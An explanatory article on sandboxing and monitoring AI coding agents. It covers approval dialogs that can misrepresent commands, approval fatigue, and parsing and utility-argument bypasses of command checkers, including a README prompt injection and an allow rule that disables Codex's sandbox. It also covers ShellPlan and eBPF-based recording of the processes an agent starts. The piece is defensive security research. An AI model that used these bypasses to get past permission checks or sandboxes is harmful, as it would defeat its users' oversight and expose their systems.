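# Sandboxing AI agents to observe the commands they run instead of relying on approval dialogs

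## How an agent's command reaches the computer and what the approval dialog shows

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's Copilot Chat to write and test software. Many of these are privileged agents, meaning that their commands run with the rights of the person who started them and can delete any file that person could delete.

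The usual safeguard is an approval dialog, an on-screen request that a person accepts or refuses before an action runs. The person decides based on what the dialog shows, and part of that text comes from the agent. The alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox and observe its commands, file changes and network requests directly. A sandbox limits what the agent's programs can read, write or contact, and something outside the agent enforces those limits. Whether people can confine and watch an agent closely enough to make it safe, and still get useful work from it, depends largely on how a command travels from a model to a computer.

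### From model output to system call

Suppose a programmer asks an agent what has changed in a project. The agent needs to run `git status`, a very low-risk command. Git is a program that tracks successive versions of files, and `git status` lists the files that differ from the last saved version.

A language model produces text, so it cannot run git itself. Instead, it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. The harness is the software around the model that receives these requests, applies rules to them and carries them out. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself." The model returns an identifier, the name of the tool and a `command` field that holds the string to run. The developer's application runs the string and sends back the output, which is the only information the model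 receives about what happened.

In Claude Code, the request has a second text field. A schema that Anthropic published with an earlier version of the product defines a `command` field and an optional `description` field, which explains what the command does in five to ten words. One of its examples pairs `git status` with "Show working tree status". The model fills in both fields, and a schema cannot ensure that the description is true.

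The harness then passes the string to its command checker, the part that reads a command's text and decides to allow it, refuse it or ask. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions, the checker tries rules that deny first, then rules that ask, then allow rules, which are stored rules that let matching commands run without a new approval. The first match decides. Claude Code applies these rules itself, so nothing in a prompt can loosen them. But the rules match the command as written, and the same program can start from a differently written command, so Anthropic warns that a rule against a program "isn't a security boundary" around it. The developer guide has a similar warning about its own sample check, which Anthropic calls "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". (The checker and the shell can also read one line in two different ways, a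 separate problem.)

The dialog normally doesn't appear for `git status`. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only, including `ls`, `grep` and the read-only forms of git, and it runs them without asking for approval. It does ask if the command line first moves to a different directory and runs git there, because git can execute that directory's hooks, which are small programs that git starts automatically at certain moments. The same `git status` command can therefore run different programs depending on the directory.

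A user who wants a dialog even for this command can add a rule that requires one. The dialog would then follow the pattern that Anthropic documents for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. It would show a title, the description, the command, a notice that the command requires approval, a question about whether to proceed, and the options. These include a plain yes, a yes that also stores an allow rule for similar commands, and a no. The harness draws the dialog and supplies the title, question and options, while the model supplies the description and command.

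If the person accepts, the harness passes the string to a shell, a program that interprets command text and starts the programs it names. The shell splits the line into words and searches the directories listed in the PATH variable for a file named `git`. To start that program, the shell makes a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which starts programs and controls files and network connections. On Linux, the call that starts a program contains the location of the program file, a set of named settings, and the argument vector, which is the exact list of words the new program receives (here, `git` and `status`).

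A process, which is a running program, exists only from this point on. It makes its own system calls and can start child processes. Git opens the index, which lists the files it tracks, gets each file's size and modification time from the kernel, and prints the result. It may also save a refreshed copy of the index, so even a "read-only" command can change a file on disk.

A command's effect can also depend on earlier commands in the session, so a user who doesn't remember those may not fully understand what they are approving. In the setup Anthropic describes for developers, one shell stays alive across tool calls, and the working directory and variables carry over from each command to the next. A changed PATH could make `git` run a different program, so Claude Code asks for approval when a command sets PATH, even if the rest of the command is read-only.

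| Step | Who or what writes the information | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the tool call | The model | Anyone who compares it with the command and understands the command |
| Command string in the tool call | The model | The harness, which holds the exact string |
| Command checker's decision | The harness, from the string and its stored rules | Anyone who has the rules and the string and repeats the match |
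| Approval dialog | The harness, partly with the model's words | The harness, which can compare the display with the stored string; the user has only the display |
| Line given to the shell | The harness | A log made at the moment of hand-over |
| Process and argument vector | The shell makes the request and the kernel starts the program | A recorder that takes its information from the kernel |
| System calls on files and network | The running programs | The kernel, or a checkpoint outside the sandbox |

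### Description, display, string and process

A user can easily mistake four things for one: the agent's description of the action, the text on the screen, the command string that the shell receives, and the processes that run. For `git status` in an ordinary project, all four agree, so the user has no reason to distinguish them. But only the processes are what the computer actually did. The description is the agent's summary, the screen text is a rendering of the command, and the command string is a request to the shell.

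The command shown in an approval dialog can differ from the one that runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study, run for a different purpose, in which paid testers worked with the agent and saw one prompt whose text the experimenters had replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The experimenters changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. A log of the dialogs would show people authorising destructive commands, but a log of the processes would show no such commands. Users should be more worried about the reverse case, in which the dialog shows a harmless command while a harmful one runs.

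Anthropic's engineers also distrust the description, at least as input to a model. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, decides in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call. The harness removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of tool calls and the output of tools, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the engineers left in the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on their test set of overeager actions. This is weak evidence about descriptions, since the set held 52 cases and the comparison changed several things at once. Still, the dialog shows a human reviewer the description that the designers thought it safer to withhold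 from an automatic one. Like the human, the classifier reviews a request before anything has run.

A command's text can show very little about the processes it starts. Anthropic advises developers to route every command through one wrapper that logs it before it runs, so that a command that hangs still leaves a trace, and logs the output afterwards. This log is good evidence of what the harness passed to the shell. But for `npm test`, it would record only those two words for the command, while npm looks up "test" in a project file and starts whatever programs that file names. Finding out which programs ran requires an execution record, which is a log of processes made by something other than the agent.

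### The 2025 finding and the vendors' answers

Researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed in 2025 that approval dialogs can misrepresent the command a person is approving (Infosecurity Magazine, *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*).

Neither vendor treated this as a flaw it had to fix. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* lists two reports sent to Anthropic on 27 and 28 August 2025. Anthropic acknowledged both and classed them as "Informative", outside its current threat model (the attacks it undertakes to defend against). Microsoft received a report about Copilot Chat on 15 October and closed it on 4 November without a fix. Its security team replied that the behaviour did not meet its classification for a vulnerability because it took several non-default actions by the user, it did not reproduce reliably across environments,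 and the product showed warnings. The team added that its severity ratings assume users review and trust the code they choose to run, and said it had passed the observation on to the engineers.

Microsoft's argument relies on the user's review, and for an agent's commands, much of that review happens in the approval dialog. If the dialog can display a command incorrectly, the argument needs other support, such as a harness that checks the displayed text against the command string, or a limit that applies whatever the user clicks. The vendors' answers still have some merit, because a vendor has to set some limit on its responsibility, and a user who opens hostile material and then clicks through warnings has contributed to the result.

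### Attention, and what a 93% approval rate means

An accurate dialog helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue and say it appeared within weeks of launch. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a higher approval figure of 97%.

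A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmless, *a* the chance that a user approves a harmless one, and *d* the chance that the same user approves a dangerous one. The overall approval rate is then

*A* = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *d*

A perfect reviewer approves every harmless request (*a* = 1) and no dangerous ones (*d* = 0), so if 93% of requests are harmless, that reviewer approves exactly 93% of them. Someone who approves 93% of requests without reading them has the same approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, accepting all the dangerous requests instead of refusing them raises a user's overall approval rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Users may also refuse a harmless request because they wanted something else done. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands,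 but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. Inattention could explain that gap, but it could be explained equally well by plans being more often worth rejecting.

Learning about attention requires measuring *d* directly, as the study with the swapped prompts did. Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the planted dangerous command, which puts *d* at about 0.86. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than any approval rate, unless the testers with long sessions were less careful to begin with.

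It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary work. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support its decision to replace most prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may therefore not apply to everyone, but it would need a very large correction before these testers could be considered a dependable last line of defence.

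Reading the dialog carefully also doesn't help a user who can't understand the command. Anthropic considers the dialog workable for Claude Code only because the typical user is a developer who understands shell commands. It built Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, on the principle that users without that knowledge should not have to judge such commands.

Many commands run without an approval dialog. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Some of these rules allow any shell command, and many more allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. The latter are nearly as permissive, because an interpreter will run whatever program it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

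Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. They seem to have largely stopped judging requests in advance and started watching the work instead, which is a crude form of observation. This depends on a person noticing problems in time, and the same engineers expect that to get harder as agents write longer commands and several agents work side by side.

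### Isolation and observation

Isolation, which limits what can happen, is a separate function from observation, which is knowing what happened. Discussions of sandboxes tend to conflate the two because the same component can do both. For example, an egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox through which all outgoing network traffic must pass, can refuse a connection and can also log it. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI lists telemetry for explaining the agent's behaviour as a further control.

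The first version of Claude Cowork ran the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and its own list of processes. Corporate security teams then asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on a company's computers, could not monitor the agent's activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the isolation containing the agent also blocked this monitoring, because the whole virtual machine appeared on the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

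It is just as easy to observe an agent without isolating it. An agent can run with all of its user's rights while a recorder logs every process it starts. If one of those processes deletes the user's files, the recorder will log the deletion but not prevent it. Even a complete log doesn't identify which actions were harmful. Anthropic notes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call".

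Unlike an approval dialog, a sandbox limits a command regardless of how it is written or how the agent describes it. According to a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, permission rules act inside the Claude Code process before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and all their child processes. If `git status` starts a hook, the hook is therefore under the same limits as git. The limits also hold after a prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as instructions. However, Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its built-in tool for reading files, which permission rules still control. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to apply it to each command. Users can therefore still be asked to approve running a command unconfined, and Anthropic admits that they may approve it out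 of fatigue.

Checkmarx, which cast doubt on the dialogs, writes that sandboxing "could be the best solution", but its researchers "find it hard to believe" that agents, especially coding assistants, can work in a proper sandbox and still be helpful. They would use one wherever it doesn't make the agent less useful. They offer no measurements, but a coding agent does have to install packages, contact servers and reach files outside its project, and each permission to do so weakens the isolation. Anthropic similarly calls its own sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Recording what the agent's processes do avoids these objections to isolation because it takes no capability away from the agent.

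## Running exactly the command that was approved

Even if an approval dialog displays a command accurately and the user understands it, the computer may do something the check did not account for, because two programs parse the text separately. The command checker splits the text into commands and words, compares them with its rules, and approves the command based on that parse. The harness then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again and may split it differently.

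Command text is hard to split correctly. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, reads `cat meeting notes.txt` as a request to print two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt`, though a person might read it as one file with a space in its name. Bash also replaces variables with their values, turns wildcards into lists of matching files, and runs commands nested inside other commands. Quotation marks change which of these steps apply. A checker must reproduce all these steps to predict what Bash will do, and one mistake can lead it to approve a harmless command while Bash runs a different one.

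Developers have put real work into these checkers. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that permission checks based on a command's syntax are a recurring design. GitHub has drafted a standard, the *Bash Command Parser Specification*, for the parser behind permissions in its Copilot SDK, a kit for developers who build on Copilot. The specification includes conformance tests, but its editors derived it from the parser's existing behaviour, so a parser could pass every test and still parse a command differently from Bash.

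Researchers keep finding such disagreements. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a parsing error in Claude Code that let an untrusted command skip the confirmation prompt. Three months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) described other parsing errors that bypassed Claude Code's read-only check. Anthropic fixed them all. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German trade-press article, describes similar flaws in two more agents, Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Mistral fixed its flaw in September 2026, a month before the public warning. Roo Code's flaw won't be fixed because its developers had archived the project in May.

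In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories about bypasses of shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concern one product, OpenClaw, so the total partly reflects which products people examined.

### What ParseGap measured

Li, a researcher at Fudan University, studied how often the checkers in eight coding agents approve commands whose effects their rules should forbid. The agents are OpenAI's Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex), Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. All eight pass the approved text to a shell. The study does not include Claude Code, and Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

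For each test command, Li's software, also called ParseGap, got a verdict from the vendor's unmodified checker. It separately ran the same text in Bash inside a container (an isolated environment with its own files) that had no network connection. It restored the project folder before every run. Monitors recorded each program that started and each lasting change to the project folder and to chosen locations outside it. Under the main policy, a command could start only programs on a short list of file-inspection tools and could not leave lasting changes.

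Let *δ*(*s*) be the checker's verdict on a text *s*, *E*(*s*) the set of effects that the monitors recorded when Bash ran it, and *F* the set of effects that the policy forbids. The checker commits a violation when

*δ*(*s*) = allow and *E*(*s*) ∩ *F* ≠ ∅

The second condition excludes attacks that don't work, such as malformed commands that do nothing, so they count neither for nor against a checker. Of roughly 4,500 candidate attacks, 4,174 had a forbidden effect in Bash. Li calls these the active cases.

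Li traced the violations to 17 root causes. Fifteen are defects, and two are permissive default settings for running an agent with no user present. Most of the defects occur at one of three boundaries, where the command that runs can differ from the one that was approved.

At the parsing boundary, a command gets through because the checker and Bash split it into words differently or place its end differently. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI share this kind of defect because both use tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser. For certain inputs, the parser treats a second command as another argument of the first. Bash runs the second command even if the user has explicitly forbidden it, because the checker never applies the rules to it as a separate command. Li tested a version of Mistral Vibe released after the September fix, which had corrected a different misreading but left this one in place.

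At the utility boundary, the checker reads the same words in the command as Bash does, but the program's arguments make it do something forbidden. Several programs that normally only print text will write to a file or start another program when given certain arguments. Li collected 55 active cases from the programs' manuals, using only programs on the approved list. Every checker allowed some of them, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. Mistral's checker allowed 20, even though Mistral had written special guards for 15 programs.

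A failure at the confinement boundary occurs when approving a command changes the sandbox, letting the command have a forbidden effect that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented. Li found this failure in Codex CLI.

One serious defect fits none of these definitions. Qwen Code's checker correctly detected a nested command and required user approval, but an allow rule for the outer command overrode that requirement.

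The table shows Li's results for the eight products and for ShellPlan, Li's proposed replacement for their checkers. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Checker | Active syntax attacks allowed (of 405) | Forbidden utility cases allowed (of 55) | Commands that were not read-only but allowed (of 316) | Read-only commands stopped (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 12 | 4 |
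| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 53 | 3 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 219 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 39 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 48 | 4 |
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Codex CLI | 3.0% | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 2 | 28 |
| ShellPlan | 0% | 0 | 0 | 12 |

(Cline's standard check has no matching list of allowed programs, so its last two figures are not strictly comparable.)

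Codex CLI allowed only 3% of the syntax attacks because OpenAI made its parser cautious. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words and a few simple operators. Otherwise, it applies its rules to the whole line as one command. Codex still allowed 39 of the 55 utility cases. Better parsing could not have blocked those 39, because Codex had already parsed them correctly. An early version of ShellPlan that did not check arguments allowed 32 of the 55.

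Li also ran the actual products with two models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. A forbidden effect occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model. In 14 of them, it occurred despite rules Li had configured to restrict the agent. The other two involved Continue, which allows shell commands by default when no user is present. These trials show that the gaps exist in the products people use, not only in checkers tested in isolation. They cannot show how often an attacker would succeed, because Li told the models directly to run the test commands.

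In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real attack, Li put the instructions in a project's README file, where an agent would encounter them as a prompt injection. With OpenAI's model, the attack worked in all four trials on OpenCode and all five on Roo Code. With DeepSeek's model, it worked in two of four trials on OpenCode and one of five on Roo Code. The choice of model clearly mattered, but there were too few trials to tell by how much.

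### The allow rule that switched off a sandbox

Li ran the 55 utility cases in Codex CLI's read-only sandbox without any allow rules, and none of them left a lasting change. Li then added allow rules for ordinary inspection programs. These rules matched 39 of the cases, and Codex runs a matching command without a sandbox, even if the user started Codex in read-only mode.

The figure of 39 comes from the checker's verdicts, not from observed breaches. But Li also monitored ten live attacks on this configuration, five with each model, and no sandbox process started in any of them. In one type of attack, an allowed text-processing program started a shell, which ran a program that the user's rules explicitly forbade.

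Li classes this as a defect, while OpenAI documents it as the purpose of an allow rule. OpenAI's documentation defines "allow" as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting," and a related page recommends rules for workflows that need a specific exception. OpenAI says its internal set-up lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that look up code changes on GitHub or inspect a server cluster. These commands have to contact other machines, which is a good reason for running them outside the sandbox.

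An inspection program that only reads local files doesn't need to run outside the sandbox. A user who writes a rule for one probably wants fewer dialogs, but the rule also lets that program run outside the sandbox. Because the rule matches only the beginning of a command, any arguments can follow, including harmful ones that the sandbox would have contained. Codex can propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully.

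Such a rule is easy to misunderstand. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026), an independent guide for companies, has a diagram showing allowed commands running inside the sandbox, but according to OpenAI's documentation they run outside it. A setting that removes a dialog should not also remove the sandbox unless the user asks for both.

### Disclosure and the vendors' position

Li reported the new defects privately on 22 November 2026 to OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the maintainers of Qwen Code, OpenCode, Cline and tree-sitter-bash. The 90-day disclosure window ends on 20 February 2027. None appears to have replied publicly or announced a fix yet. Roo Code and Continue are archived, so their maintainers received only a courtesy notice.

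A copy of OpenCode's security policy describes the permission system as a way to keep users aware of the agent's actions, and recommends a container or virtual machine for anyone who needs isolation. OpenCode's developers could fairly answer that ParseGap tested something they never presented as a security boundary. But a user who writes a rule forbidding a program expects that program not to run, and in Li's trials forbidden programs sometimes ran.

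ParseGap is a preprint by a single author, Li, who has withheld the exact inputs for unpatched defects, so outsiders can't yet repeat the parsing experiments. The utility cases are easier to check because they depend on behaviour described in the programs' manuals, and OpenAI's documentation confirms that an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox.

### How ShellPlan removes the second reading

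One remedy for problems caused by reading a command's text twice is to read it once and run the result. Li built ShellPlan to do this, replacing both the checker and the shell for the commands it accepts.

ShellPlan first compiles the text into a typed plan, a tree in which every part has a definite role, such as a program name, an argument, a variable setting or an output file. The program name must appear literally in the text, so a variable cannot supply it later. A nested command becomes a smaller plan within the larger one. ShellPlan supports only a strict subset of Bash. If the text uses anything else, ShellPlan escalates, meaning it declines to run the command and refers it to the user.

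ShellPlan then checks each program's arguments against a positive specification, a list of what that program may receive, and escalates anything not on the list. Mistral's guards instead list dangerous arguments, so they fail whenever the author forgets one. Li wrote specifications for 20 common utilities, leaving out the options that write to files or start other programs.

A project's git settings can make even `git status` start other programs, so ShellPlan also reads those settings before it runs git. It escalates unless all of them are on a list of harmless settings.

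If the plan passes, ShellPlan fills in the variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again. It then starts each program without a shell, using `execve`, the Linux system call for starting programs. The program file must lie outside the project folder, so a file in a hostile project can't run in place of a trusted program. ShellPlan doesn't change the user's sandbox settings, and approvals can't loosen them.

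### What the theorems guarantee

Li's single-interpretation theorem covers both verdicts ShellPlan can give on a text. If ShellPlan declines the text, it starts none of the text's commands and opens none of the files named for redirected input or output. If ShellPlan accepts the text, every process it starts directly is either a command from the approved plan that has passed the final checks or one of ShellPlan's own fixed, read-only tests. In either case, no part of the text reaches a shell.

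The proof is by induction on the depth of the plan. ShellPlan can execute only an approved plan, and each nested plan is smaller than the plan that contains it and is part of what ShellPlan approved. Li has published a sketch of the proof and promises to release the full version with the software.

This theorem establishes that ShellPlan ran its own approved reading of the text, which is enough to eliminate the gap between check and execution. It does not establish that Bash would have read the text the same way. Agreement with Bash still matters because an agent that expects Bash's behaviour will get wrong results from anything else. Li could only test for this agreement. On 343 commands from recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly. On a separate collection of commands, Li found one real error, where a nested command received no input and ShellPlan printed an incomplete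 line. The error did no damage, but it could have misled an agent.

A second theorem is about what the approved programs can do after they start. If a plan uses only the specified utilities, those utilities start no unexpected programs and write only to approved output files, temporary sorting files and git's index. The theorem assumes that each utility behaves as its specification describes, and that everything outside the project folder is trustworthy, including installed programs, the user's settings and the variables that the agent inherits.

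Li tested the second assumption by checking whether each of 1,213 program options takes the next word as its value. An earlier round of specifications had nine mismatches, and the final round had none. The first two audits of ShellPlan's code also found 14 security flaws, which Li fixed. Li had written a formal model of command checking and still needed several attempts to write a safe checker.

### Results and costs

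Under read-only rules, ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 active attack cases. Li wrote both the attacks and the defence, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. A benchmark with live models gives a better idea of the defence's drawbacks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks under four setups. Nobody was available to approve commands, so a blocked command failed and the model had to find another way.

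| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A model acting as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan adds negligible delay, but its loss of 19 harmless tasks matters. However, 15 of those tasks came from a group of 40 that deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan does not support. On ordinary development tasks, the six frontier models completed 36 of 36 both with ShellPlan and without any gate. The four smaller models accounted for most of the losses, falling from 33 to 18 of their 40 harmless tasks. They were much worse at finding another way to do a task after ShellPlan stopped a command.

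The judge in the comparison was a DeepSeek model that reviewed commands remotely, much like the model reviewers in some commercial products. It let six attacks succeed and took about six seconds per task, but it left 13 more harmless tasks intact than ShellPlan did. Someone who uses a small model might reasonably prefer the judge. No attacks succeeded against ShellPlan in 90 trials, but that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 4%.

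A larger drawback is that ShellPlan refuses many read-only steps in recorded sessions of real coding work. In 48 sessions on one standard benchmark, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or about 75%. In 12 sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, it admitted none of the 108 read-only steps, because every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan does not support. Changing directory and one program for numbering lines caused 198 of the 221 refusals across all 60 sessions. Li considers support for both easy to add, which is plausible, but the current version supports neither.

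ShellPlan is even stricter about changes to files. When Li permitted writing inside the project folder, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary changes there. An agent could edit files with a separate tool instead, but ShellPlan's guarantees would not cover that tool.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI. ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had succeeded against the standard product. In 23 monitored runs, a trace of system calls matched ShellPlan's log process by process, which is direct evidence that the approved commands were the ones that ran. However, ShellPlan's processes ran outside Codex's sandbox in this experiment, so Li has not shown how ShellPlan and the sandbox perform together.

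In the same experiment, a process started that no command checker could have stopped, because the agent had not requested a command and there was nothing to approve. Before the model had produced any output, Codex itself ran git to examine the project. Git then started, outside the sandbox, a program named in the untrusted project's settings.

### What remains outside the guarantee

ShellPlan is not designed to protect secrets. Li's study excluded reading files outside the project, so an approved command could print a password file without breaking any of the study's rules. The guarantee also does not cover commands that ShellPlan escalates. If a person approves one, something else has to run it, presumably an ordinary shell, which would read the command a second time.

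Programs that run other programs are harder to control. ShellPlan escalates interpreters such as Python. A user can allow project tools such as npm and pytest, which run a project's tests, but ShellPlan then guarantees only that the tool starts with the approved arguments. When Li allowed pytest in the recorded sessions, 44 of the 398 admitted commands, all of them pytest runs, had effects outside the policy.

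A coding agent that cannot run tests is not much use, so a harness also has to record the child processes that a test command starts.

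## Recording executed commands from the operating system kernel

A command that runs a project's tests can start a dozen programs that its text does not name. The kernel has to start every one of them, so a recorder in the kernel can log them as well as the command the user approved. On Linux, the usual tool for this is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel to observe or block events. Before loading each eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't corrupt memory, so an administrator can add a recorder to a running machine without modifying the kernel or the agent.

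### How a recorder catches a process start

Linux normally starts a program in two steps. A process copies itself (a fork), and the copy then uses the `execve` system call to replace its program with the new one. *Monitoring Commands Executed by Claude Code with eBPF*, a tutorial with source code, attaches its eBPF program to `sched_process_exec`, an event that occurs only after `execve` has succeeded. The argument vector is then already in the new process's memory, and the new program hasn't yet run any instruction that could alter it. Some recorders attach to the start of `execve` instead. The manual for one of them, bpftrace's *execsnoop.bt(8)*, warns that a program in the tool's log may have failed to start.

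When the event occurs, the tutorial's program reads the process IDs of the new process and its parent. It then follows the chain of parents to check whether Claude Code is among them. If so, it copies the new program's path and arguments into a buffer. A logging program outside the kernel reads them from the buffer, adds the time and prints a line.

Linux stores a command's arguments with a zero byte between them. The tutorial's program replaces those bytes with spaces to make the log readable, so deleting one file named `meeting notes.txt` looks the same in the log as deleting two files, `meeting` and `notes.txt`. A recorder should keep the arguments separate, since the zero bytes already mark where each one ends.

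*Process execution*, a guide to the open-source Linux server monitor Tetragon, shows a fuller record. For the command `whoami --version`, the record includes the program's path, its argument, the process number (51583), the user, the working directory, the start time to the millisecond, and the parent process, Bash. A separate event records the program's exit about a millisecond later. Tetragon also gives every process a unique identifier because Linux reuses process numbers.

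Each record identifies the parent process, so a reader can assemble the records into a tree with the agent at its root. A recorder that looks up a program's ancestors only when the program starts can lose the link to the agent, because if a process exits before its children do, Linux gives the children a new parent, often process 1, the ancestor of all ordinary processes. The tutorial's program stops searching at process 1 or after ten levels, so it would miss a program started by an orphaned background process. A recorder can avoid this by noting each fork as it happens and keeping its own copy of the tree.

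### Tracing with strace and hooks in the harness

An older Linux tool, strace, records system calls through `ptrace`, a system call that lets one process control another. The kernel pauses the traced process at the start and end of each system call until strace lets it continue. The resulting record is very complete, including failed calls and their results, and users can trace their own processes without administrator rights. But the pauses can greatly slow a program that makes many system calls, such as a compiler opening thousands of files. A process can also have only one `ptrace` tracer at a time, so an agent could not attach a debugger to a program that strace was already following. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel when an event occurs, so the process doesn't have to pause for an outside tracer. This makes eBPF better for recording whole working sessions, while strace is handy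 for examining one puzzling command.

A hook inside the harness is easier to install than either. Prempti, an experimental tool from the developers of the security monitor Falco, receives each of Claude Code's tool calls before the harness runs it, and can log it, refuse it or ask the user. It needs no administrator rights and also works on macOS and Windows. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, points out that Prempti receives the tool call the agent declared, not the resulting system calls. If an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it, Prempti receives `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but no record of what `main` does.

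A hook also has to judge a command by its text, so it has the weaknesses that Li found in command checkers. One of Prempti's published example rules looks for a pipe followed by `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`, which would catch a downloaded script piped straight into a shell but would not match a pipe to `/bin/bash`. A kernel record would show the path of the shell that started, however the agent had written the command.

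### What "npm test" starts

Suppose a user approves `npm test`. npm, a package manager for JavaScript, runs the project file's `pretest` step if there is one, then whatever the file lists under "test". The table below shows the dialog's single line above an illustrative record, not a captured trace, of what could run. It assumes that the project uses Jest, a common JavaScript test program.

| Process | Parent | Program and arguments | What a reader learns |
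|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog | | `npm test` | The user approved running the project's tests |
| 1 | harness | `bash -c "npm test"` | The shell received the approved text unchanged |
| 2 | 1 | `node /usr/bin/npm test` | The installed copy of npm ran, not one from the project folder |
| 3 | 2 | `sh -c "node scripts/prepare.js"` | The project has a `pretest` step, which the dialog didn't mention |
| 4 | 3 | `node scripts/prepare.js` | A file from the project ran, possibly one the agent had just edited |
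| 5 | 4 | `git rev-parse HEAD` | That file asked git which version of the project was in use |
| 6 | 2 | `sh -c "jest --ci"` | In this project, "test" means running Jest |
| 7 | 6 | `node node_modules/.bin/jest --ci` | Jest came from the project's downloaded packages |
| 8 | 7 | `node node_modules/jest-worker/build/workers/processChild.js` | Jest started a worker process to run test files |
| 9 | 8 | `curl -o data.tar fileserver/data.tar` | Code in the worker downloaded an archive from another machine |
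| 10 | 8 | `tar -xf data.tar` | The same worker unpacked the archive |

(Some shells replace themselves with the last program they run instead of starting a child. Two entries would then share a process number.)

A reviewer would pass over most of these lines. The download is worth a closer look because the user approved a test run and may not have expected it to fetch files. It could be ordinary test data. The record doesn't show what was in the archive, but it shows that the worker made the request, which narrows the search to the test files and the code they load.

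Ten processes is a realistic number. In a trace from bcc, a collection of eBPF tools, the command `man ls`, which displays one manual page, started nine programs.

### AgentSight's two streams

A kernel record shows what ran but not what the model had asked for. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source recorder that captures both. It collects data from the agent's traffic with its model and from the kernel, then tries to match the two streams.

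The traffic between agent and model is encrypted, so AgentSight reads it inside the agent's process. Programs commonly encrypt and decrypt traffic with two functions, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, from a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to both functions and copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. It doesn't need to break the encryption or use a proxy.

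For the kernel stream, AgentSight follows forks and program starts to build the process tree, and probes the system calls that open files and make network connections. An eBPF filter inside the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent, so the logging program doesn't have to sort through the activity of the whole machine.

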